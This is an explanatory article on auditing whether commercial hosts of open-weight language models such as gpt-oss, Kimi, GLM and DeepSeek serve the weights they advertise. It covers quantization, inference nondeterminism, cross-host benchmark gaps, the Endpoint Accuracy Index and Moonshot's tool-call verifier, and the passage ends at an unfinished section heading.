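# Auditing whether hosted open models match the weights they claim to serve

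## How an open model is hosted, and what counts as the same model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that training produces, and the developer publishes them as a set of files. Well-known families include DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The larger models need expensive hardware, so many customers use a host, a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 29 hosts in late 2025 on AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes and measures traffic to hosted models, and 24 of them offered at least one DeepSeek model.

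A host's customer sends text and receives text, and nothing in the reply proves which weights the host loaded, at what numerical precision, or with what software. An audit tries to establish whether an endpoint, the address at which one host serves one named model, runs the advertised model. This is harder than comparing two files because the answer depends on much besides the weights, and two honest hosts can return different text for the same prompt.

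### The path of a request

When a customer sends a mathematics problem to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models that OpenAI released in August 2025, the request may go first to a router, a service that forwards it to one of several hosts. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the company by default compares hosts on recent price, speed, reliability and the share of tool calls that come back well formed. A tool call is a structured request by the model to run an outside function, such as a web search. OpenRouter then picks a host at random, strongly favoring those that rank near the top, so the same question asked twice can reach two different companies. Customers can name the hosts they accept or filter by precision, though one of the precision labels is "unknown". If a customer asks for an output format that no host of the model supports, OpenRouter still sends the request, but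 the setting has no effect.

At the host, the request enters the serving stack, which is everything between the weights and the answer. A prompt template first turns the conversation into one string of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Templates differ between model families. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a format called harmony, which marks the author of each message and has separate channels for reasoning, tool calls and the final answer. Deployers should also delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. A host that gets these details wrong runs the correct weights on input unlike the input used in training.

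Hosts can also add a system prompt at this stage, which is a set of instructions placed before the customer's message. *AgentProv* (2026) looked for hidden system prompts by comparing the number of prompt tokens each endpoint reported with a local count of the same messages. Five of nine endpoints on OpenRouter reported extra tokens, though one reported only seven. These counts provide evidence about the prompt but little about the weights. A host may also place a safety filter before or after the model.

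The reasoning setting can matter more than any of this. For gpt-oss, a short phrase in the system prompt sets how long the model reasons before it answers. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), without tools, OpenAI measured 50.4% accuracy for gpt-oss-120b at the low level, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. Two hosts serving identical weights at different default levels could easily appear to be serving different models.

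A checkpoint is one specific published set of weights, identified by a file hash (a short code computed from the file's contents). One product name can cover several checkpoints. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, published the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026. In August, NVIDIA (2026) released a version for inference providers, converted to its own 4-bit format. The chipmaker AMD and VESSL AI have also released conversions. An endpoint called "Kimi K3" could be running any of these four checkpoints.

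Outputs can also vary with the inference engine, the program that carries out the calculation. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which changing the engine changed the outputs while the weights and settings stayed fixed. Hardware also matters. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running a model with 4-bit weights on older AMD chips without native 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the software must unpack the weights as it runs and calculate in another format.

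At each step the model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the sampling settings control how the software picks one. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, while higher temperatures make it more likely to pick others. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* page lists a recommended temperature of 1.0 and a default system prompt. If a host has different defaults, a customer who leaves these fields blank gets the host's values instead.

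Hosts may also limit the length of a model's input and output. Kimi K2 Thinking has a context window (the most text it can handle at once) of 256,000 tokens, but the listing for Featherless' *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) shows 32,768. Output caps affect reasoning models most. For example, gpt-oss-20b used more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average, so a cap of 16,000 would cut off many answers.

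Finally, a parser must recognise any tool call in the model's raw text and convert it into the structured form the customer's program expects. Kimi K2 Thinking requires an engine that supports its tool-call format. With the wrong parser, the customer's program can receive a malformed call, or none, even when the model produced a valid one.

### Quantization

Weights take up a lot of memory. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) gives the example of an 80-billion-parameter model that occupies 159.4 gigabytes, or about two bytes (16 bits) per weight. Quantization converts a model to a lower precision (a number format with fewer bits) to save memory and time.

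Together AI, itself a host, explains the simplest version. Choose a scale factor, divide each weight by it, round to the nearest whole number, and store only that number. Four bits allow 16 different values. With a scale factor of 0.2, four invented weights come out as follows:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.2 | Stored integer | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 1.85 | 2 | 0.4 |
| −1.12 | −5.60 | −6 | −1.2 |
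| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 0.94 | 4.70 | 5 | 1.0 |

A model multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the results. For the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 1, the original weights give −0.78 and the recovered weights give −1.0. Such errors partly cancel over thousands of weights, and engineers keep them low by their choice of scale factors, often one for each small block of weights.

The example uses an integer format, INT4, whose steps are evenly spaced. Floating-point formats divide their bits between a sign, an exponent that sets the size of the number, and a mantissa that holds its digits. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for language models, has seven mantissa bits. FP8 uses eight bits in total, and FP4 uses four. In the MXFP4 format, each weight takes four bits and every block of 32 weights shares one 8-bit scale (*QATFactory*, 2026). That makes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight, the figure OpenAI gives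 for the quantized part of gpt-oss.

The effect of rounding depends considerably on when it happens. Post-training quantization compresses a finished 16-bit model that has had no chance to adapt to the rounding. According to Moonshot's account of Kimi K2 Thinking, reproduced on DeepInfra's *Kimi K2 Thinking* page, the resulting loss in performance is often substantial for models that reason at length. (A later section covers how large the loss is in practice.) Moonshot therefore used quantization-aware training, which applies the rounding while the model is still learning.

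In the procedure that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, the training software keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights. For each forward pass, it rounds the copy to FP4, then converts the result to FP8 for the computation. It then applies the corrections to the master copy as though the rounding had not occurred. Over many steps, the master weights settle at values that still work after rounding. When training ends, the developer ships the 4-bit weights.

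A model's native precision is the one at which its developer trained it or released it for use. When that precision is low, a version with more bits is not necessarily closer to the original. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in INT4 and reported all its benchmark results at INT4. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as a 60.8 GiB checkpoint with MXFP4 weights in its expert layers, which hold more than 90% of its parameters. Unpacking those weights into BF16 would make them almost four times larger without adding information. Soon after the release of Kimi K3, a user opened a thread titled *BF16 when?*, and the replies pointed out that Moonshot had trained the model with MXFP4 weights and that no BF16 version existed. Featherless lists Kimi K2 Thinking as FP8, which sounds better than INT4 but is a further conversion of the INT4 original.

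An auditor needs to compare an endpoint with a reference deployment, which is a copy of the official weights run in a documented way. The reference should run at native precision, the format in which the developer released the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* uses MXFP4 for gpt-oss-120b and FP8 for GLM-5.2. For a model released in BF16, the 16-bit version is the natural reference.

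However, a format described as "native" may not have been used throughout training or across the whole model. Together AI writes that DeepSeek-V4 "trains natively in fp4", while DeepSeek's own report places the FP4 step in post-training and applies it to the expert weights and one part of the attention mechanism. A format label can also leave out the activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 for 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. AMD's *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8* stores its expert weights in the same MXFP4 format, but also quantizes activations to MXFP4.

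### Why identical weights can give different text

Two hosts that load the same file at the same precision and set the temperature to zero may still give different answers to the same prompt. Under the same settings, a single host may also give different answers when it receives the same prompt twice.

The cause is rounding during the calculation, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,230 and rounds the result, 1,234, back to 1,230. Adding another 4 leaves 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,230 and gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Formats used in practice keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of such sums.

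In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the order of addition varies mainly with batch size. Hosts process many customers' requests together, and the software splits its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no customer can see or control. Thousands of processor cores also finish at slightly different times, but this is mostly not the cause. The same calculation, repeated a thousand times on the same chip, gave bit-for-bit the same result.

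These small differences can change the output when two candidate tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model chose "have" instead. Each new token depends on all those before it, so the two answers diverged from that point on.

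Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City". This difference is harmless, but long chains of reasoning leave more room for serious ones. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. The most sensitive was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. In BF16, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and its answer length varied by some 9,000 tokens. Both variations disappeared when all calculations were done in 32 bits.

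The 9-point figure is an extreme case. The AIME has only 30 problems, and on a set of 500 mathematics problems the same model varied by about one point. Still, a customer who runs a short test once on each of two hosts could see a gap of several points even if both hosts are honest.

Engineers can remove the batch effect by fixing the order of the sums. This made all 1,000 of the Feynman answers identical, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used inference engine. The change slows inference. In a separate test by Thinking Machines Lab, a job took 26 seconds under normal settings and 42 in the deterministic version. Turning off batching altogether slows it more, and *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, describes the loss of throughput as severe. Two deterministic hosts can still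 give different answers, because results can depend on the chip and the software version. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still treats variation at temperature zero as a fact of both production and offline use.

### Four senses of "the same model"

If exact agreement is too much to require, the strictest alternative is to require that the host has loaded the same checkpoint file whose hash the developer published. Li and colleagues stress that a name on a price list does not establish this, and they separate claims about exact checkpoints from looser claims about a named variant or a model family. Even a matching file is a narrow guarantee, because it does not cover the template, the parser or the length limits.

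A customer might require only the same precision, which is what router labels describe. Two 4-bit conversions can meet that requirement and still have different weight values.

Most statistical audits check whether an endpoint has the same output distribution as the reference model, meaning the same probabilities for all possible answers to a prompt. They have to allow for some noise that an honest host would also produce. *KBF* (2026), a method for auditing resellers of model access, counts an endpoint as the same if its behaviour varies from the reference no more than the reference varies from itself, including reasonable variation from software wrappers, temperature and hardware. Auditors have to decide what is reasonable, and one who tolerates a short added system prompt will pass endpoints that a stricter auditor would fail.

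In the last sense, an endpoint serves the same model if it behaves the same on the customer's own task. Artificial Analysis uses a similar standard when it reports an endpoint's accuracy on tool use, hard questions and long documents as a percentage of the reference deployment's score. An endpoint can reach 100% with a different weights file and a measurably different output distribution if the differences affect only the wording, not the answers. An endpoint with the right file also sometimes scores lower because its parser is broken. Equal behaviour on invoices is probably enough for a company that sorts invoices, but a researcher who publishes findings about a particular checkpoint needs a much closer match.

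### Four causes of a mismatch

When an endpoint differs from its reference by more than noise, the cause may be a bug. For example, the model card of *Kimi K2.5 REAP50 INT4 W4A16*, a compressed version of an earlier Kimi model, describes a setting stored in an unusual place in the configuration file. Software that misses the setting will load the model without reporting an error but compute wrong numbers, so a host could serve the faulty model in good faith for some time.

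Other mismatches are optimisations that the host discloses. *DiFR* (2025) compared hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with a BF16 reference. It found that the host SiliconFlow diverged about as much as an FP8 copy would, and FP8 is what SiliconFlow advertised. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of endpoints, penalises undisclosed quantization, where the product name stays the same, the outputs differ materially and the price page gives no notice. It exempts hosts that signal quantization in the product name with words such as "Turbo" or "FP8".

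Hosts have a financial incentive to optimise a model without disclosing it. According to SemiAnalysis' *B300* comparison, serving the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 on NVIDIA's B300 chip costs $0.14 per million tokens in FP4 and $0.34 in FP8, at the same speed for each user. Li and colleagues found that most hosts' list prices for popular models stayed within 5% of the developer's own. A host that charges the going rate and secretly halves the precision would keep the difference, though these figures don't show how many hosts do so.

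In deliberate substitution, the host knowingly serves a different model, usually a cheaper one, under the advertised name. *API-TAIL* cites studies that document deceptive model claims among commercial resellers. Researchers often use "substitution" more broadly, for any different model or undisclosed variant, because they test only outputs. A 4-bit copy loaded by mistake produces the same text as one loaded to save money. Public records show whether a host disclosed a change, but establishing intent usually takes evidence from inside the company. *KBF* treats the rate of false alarms as its main safety measure because a wrong accusation would harm an honest host.

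## Benchmark scores of the same model on different hosts

The most direct way to check a host is to run a benchmark on its endpoint and compare the score with other hosts' scores. Within days of gpt-oss-120b's release in August 2025, users noticed that the model seemed to do better on some hosts than on others. *GPT-OSS Provider Evaluation* (Liang, 2025) reports that an OpenAI employee confirmed that correctness could vary a bit.

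Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and the hosts that serve them, then measured the differences. It gave each host the 30 problems of AIME 2025 at the high reasoning level, repeated the exam 32 times, and published the median score. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the results twice, five days apart:

| Host | 15 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
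|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |

Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the leading hosts typically solved 28 problems and Azure solved 24. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft attributed the shortfall to an old version of vLLM, a widely used inference engine, which ignored the reasoning setting and ran every request at medium. Azure's score fits this explanation because it equals OpenAI's own result at medium. After Microsoft fixed the software, Azure scored among the leading hosts. An auditor who saw only the first score could reasonably have suspected Azure of serving a smaller model.

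CompactifAI, by contrast, scored low because it sells heavily compressed versions of open models, and it advertises them as such. However, the company also promised in a press release that these versions keep the original accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with solving 11 problems out of 30.

Nobody had explained Amazon's score by 20 August. Durner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, scored below the best host by 6.3 points on science questions, 10 on the AIME and 4.9 on following instructions. He adds that later measurements were higher. Comparing a host with the best one somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the highest of ten or so noisy scores is partly luck.

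### Faults that look like a weaker model

In late 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared hosts of five open models, including gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3 235B. OpenRouter paid for the runs on its platform. The main test was GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard even for other specialists. Epoch AI ran it four times on each host and averaged the scores. It retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers.

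Scores differed between hosts for every model, though by varying amounts. The researchers traced many of the low scores to specific faults:

| Fault | Hosts affected |
|---|---|
| Refusing requests because of rate limits, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter | DeepInfra, Fireworks, GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, SiliconFlow |
| Returning empty or cut-off answers that had not reached the length limit | AtlasCloud, Fireworks, Mancer |
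| Cutting answers off at a lower limit than advertised | Cerebras, Friendli, SiliconFlow |
| Running gpt-oss-120b at the same reasoning level whatever the customer asked for | Amazon Bedrock |

A few answers also ran past a ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Epoch AI dropped some hosts from the comparison because their output limits were too low for the test. For example, gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens on GPQA-Diamond, and Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras allowed fewer.

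All of these faults can occur with the correct weights. In Bedrock's case, the reasoning setting was lost somewhere between OpenRouter and Amazon. Rate limits reflect how busy a host is, and they lowered scores here only because the researchers counted failed requests as wrong answers. This scoring fairly measures what a customer experiences, but it cannot distinguish an overloaded server from a worse model. For its own public leaderboard, Epoch AI normally reruns failed requests instead, until none remain.

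The study also found that hosts were noticeably worse at serving newer models, in this case GLM-4.6, than established ones such as Qwen3. Epoch AI attributes this to bugs that come with most releases and disappear over the following weeks or months. Demand may explain some of the gap, since GLM-4.6 also had the most rate-limit errors.

Scores on a test of this size also vary by chance. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Repeating the test unchanged produced a similar spread. Averaging four runs halves the random error, but Epoch AI notes that 8 to 32 runs are more usual and that it stopped at four because of the cost.

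The choice of interface can change a score. Most hosts accept requests in Chat Completions, a common format that OpenAI introduced. Epoch AI cites a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on a customer-service test through MiniMax's own interface than through Chat Completions. An auditor who used Chat Completions would have blamed the host or the model for a lower score caused by the request format.

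### How the Endpoint Accuracy Index works

Comparing hosts with each other does not show what the model should score, because if every host made the same mistake, the comparison would not reveal it. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Endpoint Accuracy Index, which adds a reference deployment. The company runs this deployment itself, following the developer's instructions, and publishes the full commands so that others can repeat the setup.

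It then gives the same three tests to the reference and to each endpoint:

- **BFCL-500** has 500 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The model must call the right functions with the right arguments, and must make no call when none is suitable. Each endpoint takes the test three times.
- **HLE-250** has 250 text questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Each endpoint takes it ten times.
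- **AA-LCR-25** has 25 questions about sets of long documents, with roughly 100,000 tokens of reading for each question. Each endpoint took it ten times in the first version of the index and takes it 25 times in the current one.

Artificial Analysis picked mostly harder items for all three, since easy ones rarely distinguish endpoints. It uses the developer's recommended temperature, the highest reasoning mode available, and the longest input and output the endpoint allows. These settings favor the host, so a customer who relies on the host's defaults may get a lower score than the one in the index.

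The next step is to divide the endpoint's score on each test by the reference's score and average the three ratios:

Index = 100 × (tool-calling ratio + hard-question ratio + long-document ratio) ÷ 3

One endpoint serving GLM-5.3 Flash answered 22.3% of the HLE-250 questions correctly, compared with 55.4% for the reference, a ratio of 0.403. If the endpoint matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be 100 × (1 + 0.403 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 80. Averaging here makes a large loss on the hard questions look moderate. An endpoint that failed one test completely and matched the reference on the others would still get 67.

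Finally, the company repeats each test to measure how much scores vary between runs, and uses this variation to calculate a 95% confidence interval for each ratio. The interval includes the uncertainty in the reference's own score. Because the index is the average of three ratios, its margin of error is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, divided by three. For example, three margins of 6 points give the index a margin of about 3.5 points. An endpoint counts as "below reference" only if its whole interval lies under 100.

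In the current version, the average margin is 4.3 points, so an endpoint usually has to score below about 96 before the index flags it, and the index can miss real losses. Two other GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints scored 48.4% and 48.6% on HLE-250, about seven points below the reference. If they had matched it on everything else, their indexes would have been close to 96, near the detection limit. Customers with hard reasoning tasks would benefit from checking the separate test scores as well as the index.

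### The results from November 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) covers 103 endpoints, measured between 8 October and 4 November:

| Model | Endpoints below reference | Lowest index | Highest index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | 2 of 5 | 93.4 | 99.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 10 of 26 | 67.2 | 99.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 of 16 | 78.2 | 104.0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 of 22 | 78.6 | 104.2 |
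| Kimi K3 | 2 of 12 | 91.0 | 101.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 0 of 22 | 97.5 | 101.4 |
| **All six models** | **24 of 103** | **67.2** | **104.2** |

Chance cannot explain most of the 24 endpoints that scored below their 95% interval. If every endpoint matched its reference, only about 2.5% of them, or two or three of the 103, would score that low.

The count for GLM-5.3 needs a little more caution. All endpoints of a model share one reference, so a lucky reference run would make them all look worse. None of the 26 GLM-5.3 endpoints reached the reference score of 100, even though 16 were statistically in line with it and some of those would be expected to score higher. Either most hosts lose a little accuracy on this model or the reference scored slightly high. A lucky reference run can't plausibly explain scores as low as 67.

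Some hosts rank very differently than they did in 2025. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists Amazon Bedrock at 104% of the reference, the highest of any host, Google Vertex at 78%, and Together AI, which was in the leading group on the 2025 AIME, at 81%. The newer index includes tool calls and long documents, which the AIME, a mathematics exam, does not, so Together AI's endpoint may have had the same weaknesses in 2025.

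Artificial Analysis found that output limits caused the largest losses among the low scores. Two GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints, including the one in the worked example, stopped at about 32,000 tokens, and around half of their HLE-250 responses hit that limit before giving an answer. On GLM-5.3, a limit of 16,384 tokens reduced the HLE-250 score from the reference's 63.6% to 7.6%. Request time limits and connections that closed early had a similar effect because they cut off the answers that took longest to produce.

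Two other endpoints, which scored 48.4% and 48.6%, produced about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same requested setting, although no limit had cut them off. This resembles the Azure fault of 2025, though the company does not give the reason in these cases. Artificial Analysis had seen the same pattern at the launch in August, when the lowest-scoring endpoints for GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced roughly half as many output tokens as the reference. Token counts are easy to collect, so a customer can check for this problem without running a benchmark.

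Errors in tool calls caused a third set of losses. Two of the five Muse Spark Open endpoints returned booking numbers and similar identifiers as numeric values where the tool expected text. They scored about 50% on BFCL-500, compared with 59.1% for the reference, but were within two points of the reference on the other tests. One GLM-5.3 endpoint corrupted parameter names, and another dropped some arguments. In each case, the model may have produced a correct call that the host's software then broke.

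On another GLM-5.3 endpoint, most of the HLE-250 responses got stuck in repetitive loops and never reached an answer. Another endpoint in the survey scored low on both hard questions and long documents, though the company observed no truncation or shortened reasoning. Lower precision or altered weights could produce this result, but so could an error in the host's calculation software.

### Why the DeepSeek results disagree

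OpenRouter also benchmarks the hosts it sends traffic to and publishes the scores. It uses GPQA Diamond and the airline part of τ²-Bench, in which the model plays a support agent who must follow a policy manual and use tools to change bookings for a simulated customer. A task passes only if the booking database ends up in the correct state and the agent's messages contain certain required facts, according to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*. The company also uses these scores to route tool-calling requests.

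Moustafa (2026), in *So you want to use OpenRouter?*, reproduced the board for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 as it stood on 7 September 2026. It listed 32 hosts, including DeepSeek itself. A selection shows how they spread out:

| Host | GPQA Diamond | τ²-Bench Airline |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (the developer) | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| SiliconFlow | 90.0% | 75.4% |
| Ionstream | 87.2% | 78.0% |
| Wafer | 84.1% | 76.0% |
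| Nebius | 75.6% | 65.3% |
| DigitalOcean | 75.3% | 58.4% |
| Sail Research | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| OpenInference | 70.5% | 70.8% |

On GPQA Diamond, all but the last four hosts in this table scored at least 84%. DeepSeek's own score is probably a fair baseline for that test, because it agrees with two outside measurements, 90.8% and 89.9%, in OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* listing for the model. The airline scores are noisier. OpenRouter requires only 45 graded tasks for each host and model, and at that minimum a host with a true pass rate of 75% would have a standard error of about 6.5 points. Differences of two or three points in the middle of the table mean very little, but DigitalOcean's 23-point gap is far too large to dismiss.

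Sail Research lost almost 20 points on science questions but did as well as most other hosts on tool calls. The cause may be a limit on reasoning, which would mainly hurt the science questions, whereas a weaker model would probably have done worse on both. DigitalOcean did badly on both tests with this model, but on the same day its GLM-5.3 Flash endpoint scored 89.6% and 73.3%, at least as good as the developer's own 87.0% and 73.2%, so the problem did not affect everything the company served.

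Moustafa also sent the same prompt to each host at three reasoning levels, three times per level, and reported that DigitalOcean, GMICloud, Mancer and Venice did not follow the setting properly. GMICloud still scored 89.0% and 75.8%. A host that ignores the setting can still score well if it always uses a high reasoning level.

Two months later, Artificial Analysis found all 22 endpoints of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 in line with the reference. Its *DigitalOcean* listing puts that company at 100%, and its *DeepSeek* listing puts the developer at 101%. DigitalOcean's September scores were 83% and 72% of DeepSeek's own, an average of 78%. The index would have flagged a gap that size, so a more forgiving standard does not explain the change.

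Most obviously, these are separate models. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* listing for V4.1 Flash describes a new architecture with built-in image understanding and a smaller memory cache. DeepSeek replaced that model with the 1017 version on 17 October, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. Artificial Analysis has published no index for V4 Flash 0731, so nobody has applied both methods to the same version.

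The dates differ as well. The September board showed a 32-day rolling average, which reached back to the first week after the model's release on 31 July. A host that fixed its launch problems in late August would still have had a low score on 7 September. Artificial Analysis publishes the result of a single run, so its next measurement reflects any repair. The 1017 version was also very new when the company tested it, which goes against Epoch AI's finding about new models. But hosts had already been serving V4.1 Flash for several weeks and may have needed to change little besides the weights.

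Scores also depend on how a benchmark treats errors. Artificial Analysis uses the latest run of each test, and if there are several from the same day, it takes the one with the fewest failed tasks. It reports failed requests separately, so a host can score well despite failing often. DeepInfra's gpt-oss-120b endpoint scored 98% on accuracy in the Artificial Analysis comparison but failed 31.6% of requests in Artificial Analysis's speed and reliability tests. OpenRouter counts only successful runs, so outages should not lower its scores either. But Moustafa describes replies that carried a success code and used 345 tokens but contained no answer. A benchmark that reruns such requests will report a higher score than one that marks the replies wrong.

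The change of version and the later date probably explain most of the improvement, but the published results don't show how much each contributed. Someone would have to run both sets of tests on the same endpoints in the same week to find out.

### What a score can establish

A low score shows that customers are getting less than the model can deliver, if the gap is too large to be due to chance and the auditor used the right settings. It does not show that the host loaded different weights. OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* describes the test as a cheap signal that a deployment is healthy, and attributes sudden drops mostly to faults in the endpoint or the routing. Azure, which ran an old version of vLLM, lost 13 points on the AIME because of a setting, and most of the faults that Artificial Analysis identified in 2026 also arose in the software around the model.

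A matching score is even weaker evidence about the weights. On OpenRouter's November leaderboard for GPQA Diamond, four different models scored exactly 90.2%, as DeepSeek's endpoint had for V4 Flash in September. A host could have swapped any of them for another without changing the score. A benchmark can also fail to detect smaller changes. Three endpoints served GLM-5.3 Flash at FP4, half the bits of the official version, and all three scored in line with the reference.

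Benchmarks also miss faults in abilities they don't test, so a text-only benchmark won't detect that a host mishandles images. In July 2026 Moustafa sent three simple images to hosts of two open models that accept pictures. DeepInfra's endpoint for Qwen3.5 122B read the letter K as an R and called a red square blue, while four other hosts of the same model got everything right. With MiniMax M3, the Venice and Together AI endpoints replied that there was no image, though the requests had gone through without an error.

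The questions in most benchmarks are public, so a host could also cheat by recognising them and sending them to a better copy of the model. None of these studies reports a host doing this, but none could rule it out from the scores.

Much of the difficulty comes from reducing hundreds of answers to one number. Two models that each score 90% on GPQA Diamond may miss different sets of about 20 questions. Comparing the answers themselves, or the probabilities behind them, gives an auditor much more information than comparing the totals.

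## Tool-call checks by model developers and routers

Tool calls suit an answer-by-answer comparison because a program can check each one. They are also among the first things to fail when a host starts serving a new model. Wilson (2026) explains why in *Your model isn’t bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*, written for LiveKit, which sells software for voice assistants.

Each model family learns its own format for tool calls in training. Google's Gemma 4, for example, outputs something like `call:get_weather{location:Tokyo}` between special markers when a user asks about the weather in Tokyo. If the host has no parser for this format, it returns the call as part of the message, and a voice assistant may read it aloud. Reasoning models need a second parser to separate the reasoning from the answer, and a bug in either parser can cause the call to be lost.

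The prompt template is another source of errors, since it also has to present the available tools and any earlier calls. A stray symbol that a person could ignore in a chat usually stops a program from running a tool call.

### Moonshot's K2 Vendor Verifier

After many complaints about tool calls, Moonshot AI built the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 fixed requests to each other company hosting the model and compares the replies with those of Moonshot's own official API. Half of the requests are public. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* reproduces one of these, in which a user holds a long, rambling conversation about wallpaper images and the model can search the web or fetch a page. The official API replied without using either tool.

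The first measure is whether the host calls a tool on the same requests as the official API. Suppose the counts are as follows (these numbers are invented):

| | Official API called a tool | Official API did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Host called a tool** | 1,500 | 400 |
| **Host did not** | 500 | 1,600 |

Precision is the share of the host's calls that the official API also made, 1,500 ÷ 1,900, or 78.9%. Recall is the share of the official API's calls that the host also made, 1,500 ÷ 2,000, or 75%. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

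F1 = 2 × 0.789 × 0.75 ÷ (0.789 + 0.75) = 76.9%

The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low. A host that called a tool on every request would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 50% and its F1 score 66.7%.

A score of 76.9% would pass for Kimi K2 Thinking, since Moonshot accepts anything above 73%. Moonshot tests that model at temperature 1.0, so even the official API's choices vary between runs, and the official API averaged 76% over repeated runs. For Kimi K2 0905, an earlier version tested at temperature 0.6, the official API averaged 84% and the threshold is 80%.

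The second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of a host's tool calls whose arguments fit the tool's schema, which defines the fields the tool needs and the type of each. The search tool in the wallpaper example requires a list of queries, so a call that supplies a single piece of text would fail.

Moonshot published these results on 15 November 2025. It gave exact F1 scores only for hosts below the threshold, so the others appear here as "pass":

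| Host or software | K2 0905: F1 | K2 0905: schema accuracy | K2 Thinking: F1 | K2 Thinking: schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | pass | 100% | pass | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | pass | 99.8% | pass | 99.0% |
| DeepInfra | pass | 100% | pass | 86.9% |
| Novita | pass | 100% | 72.2% | 96.5% |
| Chutes | pass | 96.7% | 68.1% | 83.0% |
| AtlasCloud | pass | 72.4% | pass | 95.7% |
| Together AI | pass | 72.0% | pass | 84.6% |
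| Groq | 69.5% | 100% | not listed | not listed |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% | not listed | not listed |
| vLLM (software) | pass | 76.0% | pass | 87.2% |
| SGLang (software) | pass | 73.1% | pass | 95.5% |

Novita missed the threshold for K2 Thinking by less than a point, but Chutes clearly called tools too often and Nebius too rarely. Chutes called a tool on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,958 for the official API. Its F1 score implies a recall of about 98% but a precision of only 52%. Nebius made 644 calls on K2 0905, about half of the official API's 1,274, and its recall works out to roughly 38%.

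The last two rows show open-source inference engines that many hosts use. On K2 0905, Together AI, AtlasCloud, and two hosts not in the table (Baseten and Volc) had almost the same schema accuracy as SGLang. The simplest explanation is that all four ran standard software with nothing added, so these scores are no reason to suspect their weights.

Moonshot advises hosts to add constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema. This should bring schema accuracy close to 100%, but it would do the same for a different model, so a perfect score is weak evidence of which weights a host loaded. All 1,042 of Groq's calls were valid, but it failed the check on when to make calls.

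### How a vLLM contributor traced the failures

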